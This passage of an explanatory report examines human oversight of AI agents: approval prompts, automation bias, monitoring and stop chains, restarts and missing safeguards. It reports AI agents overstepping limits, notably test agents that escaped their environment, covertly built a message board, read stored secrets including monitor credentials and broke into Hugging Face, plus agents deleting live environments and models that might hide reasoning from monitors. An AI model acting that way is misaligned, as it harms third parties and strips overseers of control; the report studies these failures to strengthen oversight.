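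| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Rules failed mainly because participants avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. They felt about equally in control under all three methods, so a company cannot rely on users' confidence to judge whether approval is working.

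Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between the rules and model groups was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

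People who had to approve every action blocked nearly 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen, faced only 18 decisions, and had reason to object to more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. Both results fit the idea that people review best when prompts are few and clear and danger is not too rare.

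### When reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer with enough time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can lead people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

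| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings with good advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. Requiring an expert's approval therefore does not guarantee an independent judgement. The AI was simulated, so these figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead doctors.

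*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. The net effect of AI advice therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and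 how accountable people are for the result.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments let algorithms inform important decisions if a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms reliably. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement.

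An agency can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the algorithm produces. A requirement that the person use real discretion is harder to evade, but Green found that people often use discretion badly. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. When American judges disagreed with risk scores, they frequently detained people whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

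The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it precisely, but reviewers are generally supposed to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers can already disagree without improving the outcome, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but encouraging disagreement helps only if people disagree in the right cases.

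Green's second objection is that an approval step can make a poor system look safe and leave the reviewer to take the blame. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to buy the system. By the chief's account, it was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a shop could give its clerk three seconds to check a refund, then blame the clerk if the refund was a mistake.

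Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would review and approve that justification. This would move the burden of proof from the clerk to the organisation. It would also slow adoption, which a government under pressure to cut costs may resist.

Some evidence does support human review. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer can also help. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a clerk can check whether an order exists or whether a command will delete a live database. Green's argument is therefore stronger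 against asking people to second-guess risk scores than against having them verify a few facts before an agent acts.

### The Amazon outages

Two sets of outages at Amazon led to disputes over whether AI was to blame and whether engineers needed more approval. The first was a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Several anonymous employees told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

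In a public reply in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It described the event as very limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It also said it had begun requiring peer review for access to production systems.

The two explanations are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a destructive command that the access controls wrongly let through. Amazon's decision to add peer review suggests it saw value in having a second person check, whatever the cause. Its leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use the tool weekly and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. This is clear deployment pressure, but no published evidence shows that it caused the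 outage.

The second set of outages hit Amazon's shopping website in early March 2026. In one, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and some could not check out or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

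The *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026) for *‘Proceed with caution’* in *Fortune*, and its own statement also called reports of new approval requirements false. Amazon said that one incident involved AI, because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still presents the extra senior reviews as Amazon's response. The public evidence does not settle whether Amazon ever adopted them.

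According to Amazon, the AI's advice in the wiki incident reached the live system only after a person accepted it. A senior reviewer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but might equally have trusted it. Senior review would also create a bottleneck. If ten engineers each made five AI-assisted changes a day and each review took 20 minutes, one senior engineer would need almost 17 hours a day to review them all.

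### Approving actions or supervising the agent

Bengio and colleagues find that the major agent platforms share the principle that an agent should pause before a consequential action, give a person the relevant information, and resume only after an explicit decision that the system records. A person can prevent harm from the action only under this arrangement.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. It prefers that people supervise an agent and intervene when something goes wrong. Its study of real use, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, suggests that experienced users already work this way. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have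 completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from checking each step to watching for trouble. The interruption figures are only weak evidence that users catch danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

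Supervision works best when mistakes develop slowly. The architect whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed described watching an agent step by step and interrupting early when it went wrong. That could prevent an afternoon's work on the wrong feature, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. To halt a running agent, the supervisor also has to be watching and have working stop controls.

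In the earlier formula, p × H × (1 − u) × (1 − f), the value of a check depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. The clerk in that example missed 10% of dangerous actions. The table repeats the calculation with the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, keeping the same invented costs and a price of €0.50 per check.

| Action | Average saving if the clerk misses 10% | If the clerk misses 86.4% |
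|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | €0.01 | Less than €0.01 |
| Make a payment | €0.90 | €0.14 |
| Delete the live database | €9 | €1.36 |
| Send out a customer's record | €90 | €13.60 |

With an inattentive clerk, requiring approval is no longer worthwhile for ordinary payments, but it still is for the last two actions. If the shop stops asking about payments, the clerk will also have fewer prompts to read and may miss less. This favours requiring approval only for a few actions that nobody can undo or that could do severe damage before anyone could intervene. A classifier and ordinary supervision can cover the rest.

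That list is hard to choose because an agent can do unwanted things without taking any of the listed actions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. Attackers could also trick reviewers into approving harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

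The shop can test its own approval step by copying Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally insert a fake request that any attentive clerk should reject, make sure that approving it has no effect, and count how many are approved. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. If the clerks still miss most of the fake requests, the shop should use fewer prompts or change what they show before giving the agent more power.

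## Monitoring a running system and being able to stop it

If the shop asks its clerk to approve only the riskiest refunds, most of the agent's work goes ahead without human approval, so the shop has to notice when the agent goes wrong and halt it before the damage grows. That takes six steps, from recording what the agent does to deciding when it may run again.

### From a signal to a halt

| Step | At the refund shop | How it can fail |
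|---|---|---|
| Record | Software logs every payment | The log misses payments made by another route |
| Detect | A rule finds two payments for one order | Nobody wrote a rule for this kind of fault |
| Alert | The system phones the worker on duty | The message goes to an inbox nobody reads |
| Judge | The worker decides whether something is wrong | The worker assumes the accounts team is handling it |
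| Stop | The worker halts the agent | Payments already in the queue still go out |
| Approve a restart | A named manager agrees that the fault is fixed | The agent restarts by itself overnight |

Knight Capital got as far as detection in 2012, but nobody had set up its warning emails as alerts.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) list several ways a command to stop a program can fail. The command may depend on the program shutting itself down, which an unresponsive program won't do. The agent may have started other programs that keep running without it. Stopping halfway through an operation can also corrupt data, for instance, if the refund agent has deleted an old order record but not yet written the new one. When a normal shutdown fails, they recommend cutting off the machine's network connection, revoking the agent's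 credentials or shutting down the infrastructure it runs on.

An alert does not guarantee that an agent will stop, either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for software developers that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after they happen. The service can block later requests if the developer's software connects to the model in a way that lets OpenAI recognise them as part of the same conversation. Otherwise it can only send alerts, and it does not cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. A notice that OpenAI has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so the developer has to check. The service cannot undo earlier actions, and OpenAI still advises human approval for consequential actions.

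### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

The simplest monitors check actions, such as payments, commands and network traffic, against fixed rules. They take few resources to run, but a single action often looks the same whether or not anything is wrong. The refund agent might open a customer's file to check an order or to copy the address for somebody else.

Other monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Usually a second language model reads this text alongside the actions and flags anything suspicious. If the refund agent writes that a claim is invalid but that paying it will close the case faster, the monitor has evidence that the payment record does not contain. Agents can be frank about what they are doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that noted it was attacking another company's service and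 called this "arguably unauthorized".

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how AI laboratories monitor the coding agents their own staff use. One model reads the agents' sessions and flags some of them. A second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest, and a small team of people reads a few of the summaries. OpenAI had reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and led to roughly 1,000 moderately serious escalations in five months, or about seven a day. At Anthropic, people reviewed about 30 summaries a week.

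A team that can read 30 summaries a week needs a monitor that raises very few false alarms. If agents ran 30,000 harmless sessions a week, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 30 false alarms and use up the team's capacity. A second filter can remove many of them, but it may also discard a dangerous session.

Monitors can also become outdated. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might replace the model behind its agents overnight while its monitor is still tuned to the old one. Staff may gradually delete rules that have not caught anything and add exceptions to save time. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can weaken monitoring, code review and access limits at the same time.

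Monitoring written reasoning works only while models write down what they are doing. CSIS, an American think tank, warns in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning. This could happen, for example, if a developer accidentally scores the reasoning during training, which could teach the model to write whatever scores well. Even if a model learned in this way to stop mentioning bad goals, its reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. If so, a monitor could catch a harmful action in progress even when the reasoning no longer reliably shows the model's aims.

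### Why the chain must be faster than the harm

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside an AI company partly in terms of time. People have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes soon enough to prevent serious harm. One of the eight hazards they identify is an AI that acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene. For any action that matters to safety, their first timing constraint amounts to

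time to detect + time to judge + time to stop < time until serious harm

The second constraint applies when the chain is too slow. The company must notice the gap, then slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers can keep up. The third applies after harm has occurred. The company must halt the agent, review everything it did while oversight was too slow, repair the damage and change the design before letting it run again.

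Suppose the refund agent starts sending one wrong payment of €80 every minute. The shop takes 20 minutes to detect the fault, 8 to judge it and 2 to stop the agent. By then, 30 payments totalling €2,400 have gone out. If the shop holds every payment for an hour before sending it, the same staff with the same monitor can cancel all 30, but honest customers also wait an extra hour for their refunds.

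Some harm, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happens too fast for any response that depends on a person, so only a protection already in place can help. Monitoring itself can also be slow. Carlucci and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviewing their coding agents' sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive when someone has already added the agent's code to the company's software.

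A faster monitor removes only part of the delay. Carlucci and colleagues also consider cases in which a person recognises the danger but has to wait for the organisation's procedure, fears the consequences of stopping, or assumes someone else will act. Stopping an agent that is working properly is also an error, because it can make colleagues less willing to obey the next command. The researchers worked out these possible failures for a generic company from public documents, with help from language models, and do not estimate how often each one happens.

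### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber had removed other protections.

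The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber feared that the two systems' radars would interfere, and the brakes were not designed to choose between conflicting commands. Uber's system only partly replaced the Volvo's emergency braking. In an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false. If it then calculated that it could not avoid the crash, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

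About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the woman but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
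| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and begins its one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for any driver to use, so the design depended on the operator noticing the danger unaided. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The NTSB concluded that people monitor automation very badly and become less likely to notice a failure as the automation becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

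Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was testing its own brakes and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, also found in track tests that the standard car could avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down considerably.

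After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict between its radar and Volvo's automatic braking by changing the radar's frequency, so the braking could stay on. It also restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI protected the products it sold better than the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. During those tests, agents left their test environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

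OpenAI already had several safeguards that might have prevented this. Its customer products came with instructions that discouraged harmful actions, classifiers that blocked dangerous requests, and a second model that reviewed risky steps. It also monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. None of these safeguards was active in the tests. The 99.9% monitoring coverage it had reported earlier was for internal coding and did not include this riskier work.

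The tests were meant to measure the models' maximum cybersecurity capability, so there was a reason to switch off some safeguards, such as a classifier that blocked attacks and would have lowered the score. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, because it does not stop the model from attempting the task.

In August OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. It replayed the incident with the reasoning monitor it was then using and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although a replay cannot show what the team would have done. It also built a new test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. When the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions, its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI's technical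 report attributes a similar drop to the set-up of Codex, the company's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, but objects to treating this as a reduction in misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers did not want. The objection is sound, because catching a model as it breaks out does not remove its tendency to try. Monitoring would still have given OpenAI a chance to protect Hugging Face while it worked on the misalignment itself.

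Some signals did reach OpenAI's staff before the breach, even without the reasoning monitor.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Staff do not escalate the matter |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
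| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after a shared service fails | Staff find a serious compromise, repair the service and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool reports unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Different steps failed on different dates. In May the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. On 27 June the recording, detection and alert all worked, and responders found the message board, but staff decided to let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as both missing warnings and failing to act on them.

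On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker who controls a monitor could prevent it from detecting harmful activity, so a monitor needs protection from the agents it watches.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the May and June warnings and the slow response on 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had little to gain from inventing such embarrassing details, but outside investigators might have learned more about why staff let the June test continue.

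### Who may stop the system

Carlucci and colleagues examined what AI companies publish about their safety arrangements. They found an officer who can let staff use a new model internally before a full audit, but no named person who can pause or restrict a model. Companies may have assigned that job privately. If they haven't, the person on duty has to work out during an emergency whether stopping the model is allowed.

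In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also began requiring reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors alert security staff and researchers, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

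When nobody is sure whether an alert is real, this rule requires anyone who wants the experiment to continue to show that the alert is false. Without the rule, a researcher who wants to stop an expensive experiment may feel obliged to prove that it is dangerous.

A small calculation supports pausing under uncertainty. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm if the activity continues and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing costs less on average when

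q × H > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless pause costs €10,000 and the harm would cost €1 million. Pausing is then worthwhile once the chance of real danger exceeds about 1%, so staff should not wait until they are convinced the danger is real. Frequent false alarms would still be expensive, and they could tempt people to declare alerts false to keep an experiment running.

If the 30-minute rule had covered the alert of 19 July and somebody had been paged immediately, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. However, OpenAI announced the rule for its reasoning monitors, and both alerts came from security tools.

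The rule does not help against harm that takes seconds, and OpenAI's target for sending a notification is another 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. Paging can also fail if nobody answers. OpenAI is therefore building tools to end a test automatically when staff do not respond, and to halt all tests of one kind at once. For severe problems, it eventually wants monitors to shut systems down without waiting for a person. Such monitors would need a very low false positive rate, because no one would check for errors before the shutdown.

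In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stopped a test much faster than OpenAI did on 19 July. On 28 July 2026 the institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, it stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

### Approving a restart

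Stopping a system gives staff time to find out what went wrong, but they may restart it before they have done so. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI's responders fixed the weaknesses they had found and removed the agents' credentials, but they did not understand how the agents were working together. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

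Whoever approves a restart therefore needs to ask whether the agent will try again, as well as whether the route it used last time is closed. For the refund agent, they might run it on copies of past claims to check that it no longer pays twice, then let it handle a few real claims with every payment on hold.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its newest models intended for release, and let some research resume only under new controls. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI said this had cost it significant money and delayed its research.

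## How often the safeguards are missing, and why

Nobody knows what share of AI systems run without interpretability, rollback or human oversight, because companies rarely describe such gaps when nothing has gone wrong. The public learned which safeguards OpenAI had left off during its cybersecurity tests because its agents broke into another company and OpenAI then published a report. The available counts measure narrower things, such as what developers publish about their agents or the increase in code that skips review.

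### What developers publish about their agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues gathered public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept publicly available, general-purpose products that can do most of a task alone. Of the 30, 12 were chat products, 5 worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 automated office work for businesses.

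Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, known incidents and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws). The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries across 30 agents, or 56%. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

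| Kind of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business automation | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The figure of 135 does not include missing rollback plans or stop buttons, because none of the eight fields covers them. Staufer and colleagues recorded approval, monitoring and emergency stops separately, and those findings are more relevant to how often safeguards are missing.

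| Control | Findings among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 run autonomously with no documented stop |
| Monitoring | 10 show detailed actions and reasoning; 6 show only summarised reasoning; 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
| Approval | 3 command-line tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |

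The four agents without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the stop halts every agent at once or withdraws the whole deployment, which makes it too blunt for everyday use. If the shop used such a platform, a night-shift worker who suspected the refund agent would have good reason to hesitate, because stopping it would also stop the agents that handle stock and deliveries.

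Approval can also depend on how a customer sets up the product. Breeze requires approval by default when a business creates an action, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a database changes, can work in the background without approval. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give users no easy way to step in once a task has started.

A safeguard may exist even if no public document mentions it. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or have a stop button that its manual omits. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" only when they confirmed that a safeguard was absent. They read only English and Mandarin documents, so they may have missed information in other languages. Their counts also changed as they revised the work. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI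 bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the later paper reports 227.

The researchers did not test any of the 20 stop buttons, so a published safeguard may not work. Gaps in the documentation still matter to customers. A shop cannot compare two agents' safety results if neither developer has released them, and its staff are unlikely to find an undocumented stop button in an emergency.

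Staufer told the university that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by writing about the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. This matters because an agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what it can damage. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project cannot yet show whether disclosure is improving because only 9 fields stayed the same after the 2024 edition.

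### What engineering teams have in place

The best count of how many teams can roll back a model is old and covers only Google. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 checks for machine learning systems and reports on interviews with 36 teams about them. One check is whether the team can quickly and safely return to an earlier model. Others are whether it tries new models on a small share of traffic first, and whether an engineer can follow the model's calculation for a single example, a basic form of interpretability.

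No single check was in place at more than 80% of the 36 teams, so at least 8 had not put the rollback check in place, although some of those might have managed a rollback in an emergency without having practised one. Most checks were used at least partly by half the teams or more. These teams worked at a company with a strong testing culture and built conventional prediction models, so the figures are weak evidence about a small firm with a language-model agent today.

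The scoring method is still useful. A team gets half a point for doing a check by hand and a full point for automating it. The checks fall into four groups of seven, and the final score is the lowest group total. A team with 6, 5 and 7 points in three groups and 1 in the fourth gets a final score of 1, so good work on data does not make up for a lack of monitoring.

An overall average can hide a missing safeguard. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) includes a sample assessment of a production system that the business depends on. The system scores 84 out of 100 for quality, yet nobody can roll it back to a previous version. On the framework's stricter scale, it reaches level 1, when its importance calls for level 5.

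Recent surveys show more about why monitoring is difficult than about how many teams skip it. In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), 116 practitioners described their main monitoring problems, most often having to build their own tools, choosing suitable measurements, and having no experience of the work.

### Code that nobody reviews

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has newer figures on one form of human oversight, the review of code before it enters a product. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI coding tools least to the two when it used them most. Code changes that entered the product without any review, by a person or an AI agent, rose by 31.3%.

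This does not mean that 31.3% of changes went unreviewed. Faros gives no starting rate, so the share could have gone from 1% to 1.3% or from 20% to 26%. If the figure counts changes instead of measuring their share, part of the rise comes from greater output, because each developer also merged 16.2% more changes. The share without review would then have risen by about 13%:

1.313 / 1.162 ≈ 1.13

The comparison cannot prove that AI tools caused the rise, since other things changed at these companies over the same period. Faros also left out results that were not statistically significant, and it has a commercial interest in convincing managers that they need better data.

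Its other figures offer a plausible explanation. The median wait for a first review rose by 157%, and the average change grew by 51%. When reviewers have larger changes to read and a longer queue, a developer with a deadline has more reason to skip review. The senior sign-off reported at Amazon would lengthen that queue.

None of these sources ranks interpretability, rollback and human oversight by how often organisations leave them out.

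| Source | Interpretability | Rollback | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | Following one calculation | Rollback and canary releases | Monitoring, but not approval |
| Staufer and colleagues | Visible reasoning only | No figure | Approval, monitoring and stops |
| Faros | No figure | No figure | Review of code changes |

Breck and colleagues come closest to ranking the safeguards by how often they are missing, because they scored rollback and debugging on the same scale. However, they published the average for each check only as a graph and did not ask about approval. The three sources can't be combined into a ranking because one counts teams, another counts products and the third counts changes to code.

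### Why teams leave safeguards out

A safeguard has little to show for itself while nothing fails. Suppose that 5% of the shop's releases contain a serious fault and that it makes ten releases a year. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A manager who cancels the rollback drills therefore has a 60% chance of finishing the year with quicker launches and no visible loss. The manager may then conclude that the drills were a waste of time, although the next release is as risky as before.

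Staff may also hide the failures that would show why a safeguard is worth having. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. Breck and colleagues introduced their score partly because postponed engineering work is hard to measure, and therefore hard for a team to put ahead of a new feature.

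The team that releases a product also pays for the safeguard, while much of the harm from going without falls on others. Let p be the chance of a failure, H its total harm, b the share of that harm that the team bears, and C the cost of a safeguard that would prevent it. The safeguard is worthwhile for everyone together when p × H > C, but for the team only when

b × p × H > C

With invented figures of p = 5%, H = €400,000 and C = €5,000, the safeguard saves an average of €20,000, four times its cost. If the team bears only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard saves the team €2,000, a net loss of €3,000. The team would have to bear at least a quarter of the harm to break even. Customers wrongly denied refunds, or a support department that answers their complaints, bear costs that do not appear in the development team's budget.

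Lowering C can therefore help as much as raising awareness of the risk. The Google teams that used canary releases usually did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found the process so painful that they said they would never do it again. If the shop buys a platform with version history and staged releases built in, its developers no longer have to argue for either before every deadline.

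Some people who want a safeguard lack the authority to insist on it. At the same workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little power in their team and had to compromise on practices they considered important. Similarly, a concern about the refund agent can fail to reach anyone who controls the launch date, even if it comes from the person who understands the agent best.

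Teams can also skip checks because they expect another team to catch problems. Several of the Google teams told interviewers that they needed no separate checks on their data because a larger team supplied it and would notice any problem. Others relied on downstream engineers to notice bad predictions. Breck and colleagues accepted that this gives some protection, but pointed out that a small system's errors can be hidden by the ordinary variation of a large one. The larger team must also know whom to contact when it notices a problem.

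Responsibility for an agent can also be split between companies. HubSpot provides the tools for building a Breeze agent, OpenAI provides the model, and the customer decides what the agent will do. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found that agent-building platforms often leave guardrails to the customer.

### A model of a race between developers

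Competition adds a further reason to cut safeguards, because a cautious developer may lose to a less cautious one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They were thinking of a race to build the first very powerful AI, and they made these assumptions:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
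- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

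In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay where they are. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning safely instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins. Since it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, that cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

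s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. With μ = 1 it comes to:

| Number of teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
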